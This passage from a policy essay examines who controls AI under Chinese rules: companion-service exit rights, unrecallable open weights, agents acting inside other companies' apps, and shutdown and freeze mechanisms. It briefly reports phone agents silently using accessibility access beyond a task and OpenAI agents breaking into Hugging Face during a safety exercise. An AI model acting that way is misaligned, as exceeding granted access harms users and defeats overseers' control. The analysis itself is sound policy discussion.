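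| A released open-weight model causes harm | Whoever runs the copy; the CAC, if it is a public service in China | Stopping or retraining that copy; action against the service | 2023 measures, for public services only |
| An agent acts for its user in other companies' apps | The user; the agent's maker; the app's owner; regulators in sensitive sectors | Withdrawing authorisation; changing the agent; blocking it; filing, testing and recall | 2026 policy on agents; the app's own terms |

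If a user in Shanghai asks a Chinese chatbot about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and it declines to answer, she can close the window or try another service, but the 2023 measures give her no way to make the model answer. The provider could retrain the model to change the reply, and the CAC could order the provider to do so.

An engineer would call this system controllable. The machine is obeying people, so the idea of humans controlling machines doesn't resolve a dispute between people. Only the party-state answer implies that the provider and the regulator will prevail over the user.

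### Leaving a companion service

The CAC and four other bodies issued the rules on human-like interaction on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services to the Chinese public that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and keep up an emotional exchange with the user. Customer service and work assistants are not covered unless they do the same.

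Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit the service (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, 2026). When a user asks to leave through an on-screen window, by voice or with a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not keep the user there by continuing the conversation. The draft had applied this duty only to "emotional companionship services", a term it left undefined, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out. The final article applies to every service the rules cover. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, classifies Article 19 as a user right.

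This is the right to leave from the 2021 norms, but violations now carry penalties. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can lose permission to run the service and be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if its conduct harmed someone's life or health. Article 10 also covers control in the other direction, barring providers from making control of users' minds a goal of the service.

The same rules give other people more control over the user. Providers must watch for extreme emotions and signs of dependence, and remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or the emergency contact they named at registration. Guardians of minors can block particular characters and limit spending, and minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. App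 stores must check the provider's assessments and filings, and remove or suspend apps that break the rules.

Regulators have authority over all of them. A provider must submit a security assessment when it launches a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Banned content includes anything that goes against core socialist values, as it does for chatbots.

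Two of these duties can conflict. If a man tells his virtual friend that he wants to die and then types the exit command, the provider must end the conversation under Article 19, but must also offer him help and contact someone under Article 13. It can do both by stopping the chat and making a call, but it cannot keep him talking until help arrives, as a human listener on a crisis line would try to do. The drafters did not say which duty comes first.

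Concern about citizens' dependence on machines explains Article 19 better than the state's interest in its own power does. Users can exercise their control immediately and without anyone's approval, but only over their own sessions. Analysts at Just Security, a law and policy site, think the United States should learn from the Chinese approach and treat emotional dependency as a risk for people of all ages.

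### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, only the person running each copy can stop or change it. That person may be a criminal, and a malicious model that does what its owner wants is still under human control. It is uncontrolled only if "control" means control by humanity through some authority, and Framework 2.0 does not specify which authority.

As a remedy, Weng proposes that if any region detected an extreme risk in an AI system, the authorities could freeze particular functions in all similar systems worldwide until safety assessments were complete. This would require a way to reach every running copy. A company can reach a model it runs as a cloud service, but a model file on a private computer has no built-in connection to the company, and its owner could probably remove any that came with the software. The policy on agents lists product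 recalls for sensitive sectors, but recalls have the same limit because the vendor must be able to find the product.

Sheehan and Singer describe the Chinese government as generally supportive of open models, and the policy on agents encourages work on open-source frameworks and tools. This support is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the party-state answer, because a government that wanted power over every Chinese model would discourage open release. Open release is less of a problem for a government that mainly wants to control what the Chinese public sees, because anyone who offers an open model to that public still has to file it.

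### An agent inside other companies' apps

In early December 2025, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into its operating system. The agent can read the screen and tap it as the owner would. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that WeChat, Taobao and Alipay blocked it within days, and that banks could not tell the agent's actions from their customers'. *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (Caixin Global, 2025) reports that Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied targeting the phone. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake", and its defenders saw the dispute as a commercial fight over users and data.

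An industry committee had published guidelines on 1 December barring agents from imitating the user to get past other apps' verification. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* adds that double authorisation, in which both the user and the app must agree, would still take time.

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the CAC and two economic ministries issued their policy on agents on 8 May 2026, in a drive to speed up the use of AI across the economy. The policy lists tasks more than it imposes duties, but it is more exact than Framework 2.0 about who decides, because it names the user. The authorities want clear boundaries between decisions only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone. In Geopolitechs'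 translation, users keep "the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions".

Suppose a woman asks her agent to order dinner. It might choose the restaurant by itself, ask before spending more than 200 yuan and never change her bank password. She can overrule the agent at each point, but if Alipay refuses to deal with it, she cannot overrule Alipay. The policy has no clause on whether a company must admit an agent that its customer has authorised, and only encourages app and device makers to cooperate. None of the four answers covers control by another private company with its own security rules and commercial interests.

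The user's authority also depends on what she knows. Sacks reports that researchers at the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute examined six phones with AI agents. They found that the agents used accessibility functions, designed to help people with disabilities, to read everything on the screen without telling the user. Some phones turned this access off after the task, but others turned it on to hail a ride and left it on.

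Regulators' role depends on the field. In sensitive sectors, they are to decide which uses of agents are permissible and can require filing, testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies on self-assessment, platforms and industry rules. Officials will therefore have more control than the borrower over an agent that approves loans, but they mostly won't control one that books restaurants.

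### Is technical control already state control?

The word "therefore" in Sheehan and Singer's phrase "human—and therefore the party's—control" contains an argument that technical controllability and state control cannot be separated in China. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A regulator can order a company to correct or stop a model only if the company is able to do so.
2. Whatever makes a model easier to correct or stop therefore adds to what the regulator can order.
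3. A Chinese company has little prospect of refusing.

So whoever makes AI controllable in China makes it controllable by the state.

The first step is sound, but it makes technical control necessary for state control, not sufficient. If people lose control of an AI, the party loses it too, but people can also have control that the party lacks, as Perplexity did when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer censored questions. The third step is about Chinese courts and companies, and would be false in Italy, even with the same model and the same stop command. Laws, contracts and passwords determine who may use the ability to intervene.

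This reply is right about the concept but overlooks that engineers also distribute power when they decide where to put a control point. A stop button on a factory machine gives control to whoever stands next to it, while Weng's worldwide freeze would give control to a central operator. These two kinds of control can conflict. Under GB/T 36630, the 2018 standard on IT products, a supplier may not control a customer's product over the network without authorisation. A remote freeze of the kind Weng wants, if applied to such a product without its owner's consent, would give the authorities more control over it and the customer less.

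Many Chinese experts trust agents to be contained by limits that Geopolitechs lists as computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. A cloud company sets the computing quota, a bank sets the credit ceiling, an app's owner sets the permissions and an operator controls the shutdown. The state could take charge of all four, but it would have to reach four kinds of company. The experts may also have too much faith in such limits, since OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

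### What each answer predicts

The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI law, according to China Policy. TC260 is preparing its standard on grading AI risks. The policy on agents supports mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security, and proposes platforms where agents would register and receive digital identities.

| If "controllable" means | Coming rules should contain | Evidence against it would be |
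|---|---|---|
| An engineering property | A definition, named control points and tests such as the time a system takes to stop, whoever the operator is | The word appears again and again without a test |
| Human control over machines | Duties for powerful models inside companies and laboratories, and reports of runaway behaviour | Developers who don't serve the public remain exempt |
| Control by the party-state | Filing for agents that reach the public, power for the CAC to disable them, and limits on releasing weights | Users gain powers that regulators cannot override, and open release stays welcome |
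| All of these | The phrase in headings and general principles, with a different content in each document | One definition that later laws and standards all adopt |

The last answer is the easiest to satisfy because almost any mixture of rules would fit it, but it excludes a shared definition. Readers can check for one by comparing the grading standard with the standards for agents when those are published.

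The registration platforms may show sooner who is meant to be in control. An agent will need a digital identity to use other companies' services, so whoever can revoke that identity can block the agent from all of them at once. The drafters could give that power to the user who authorised the agent, the developer who built it, the platform or the CAC. If they give it to more than one, they will also have to decide whose order takes priority when orders conflict.
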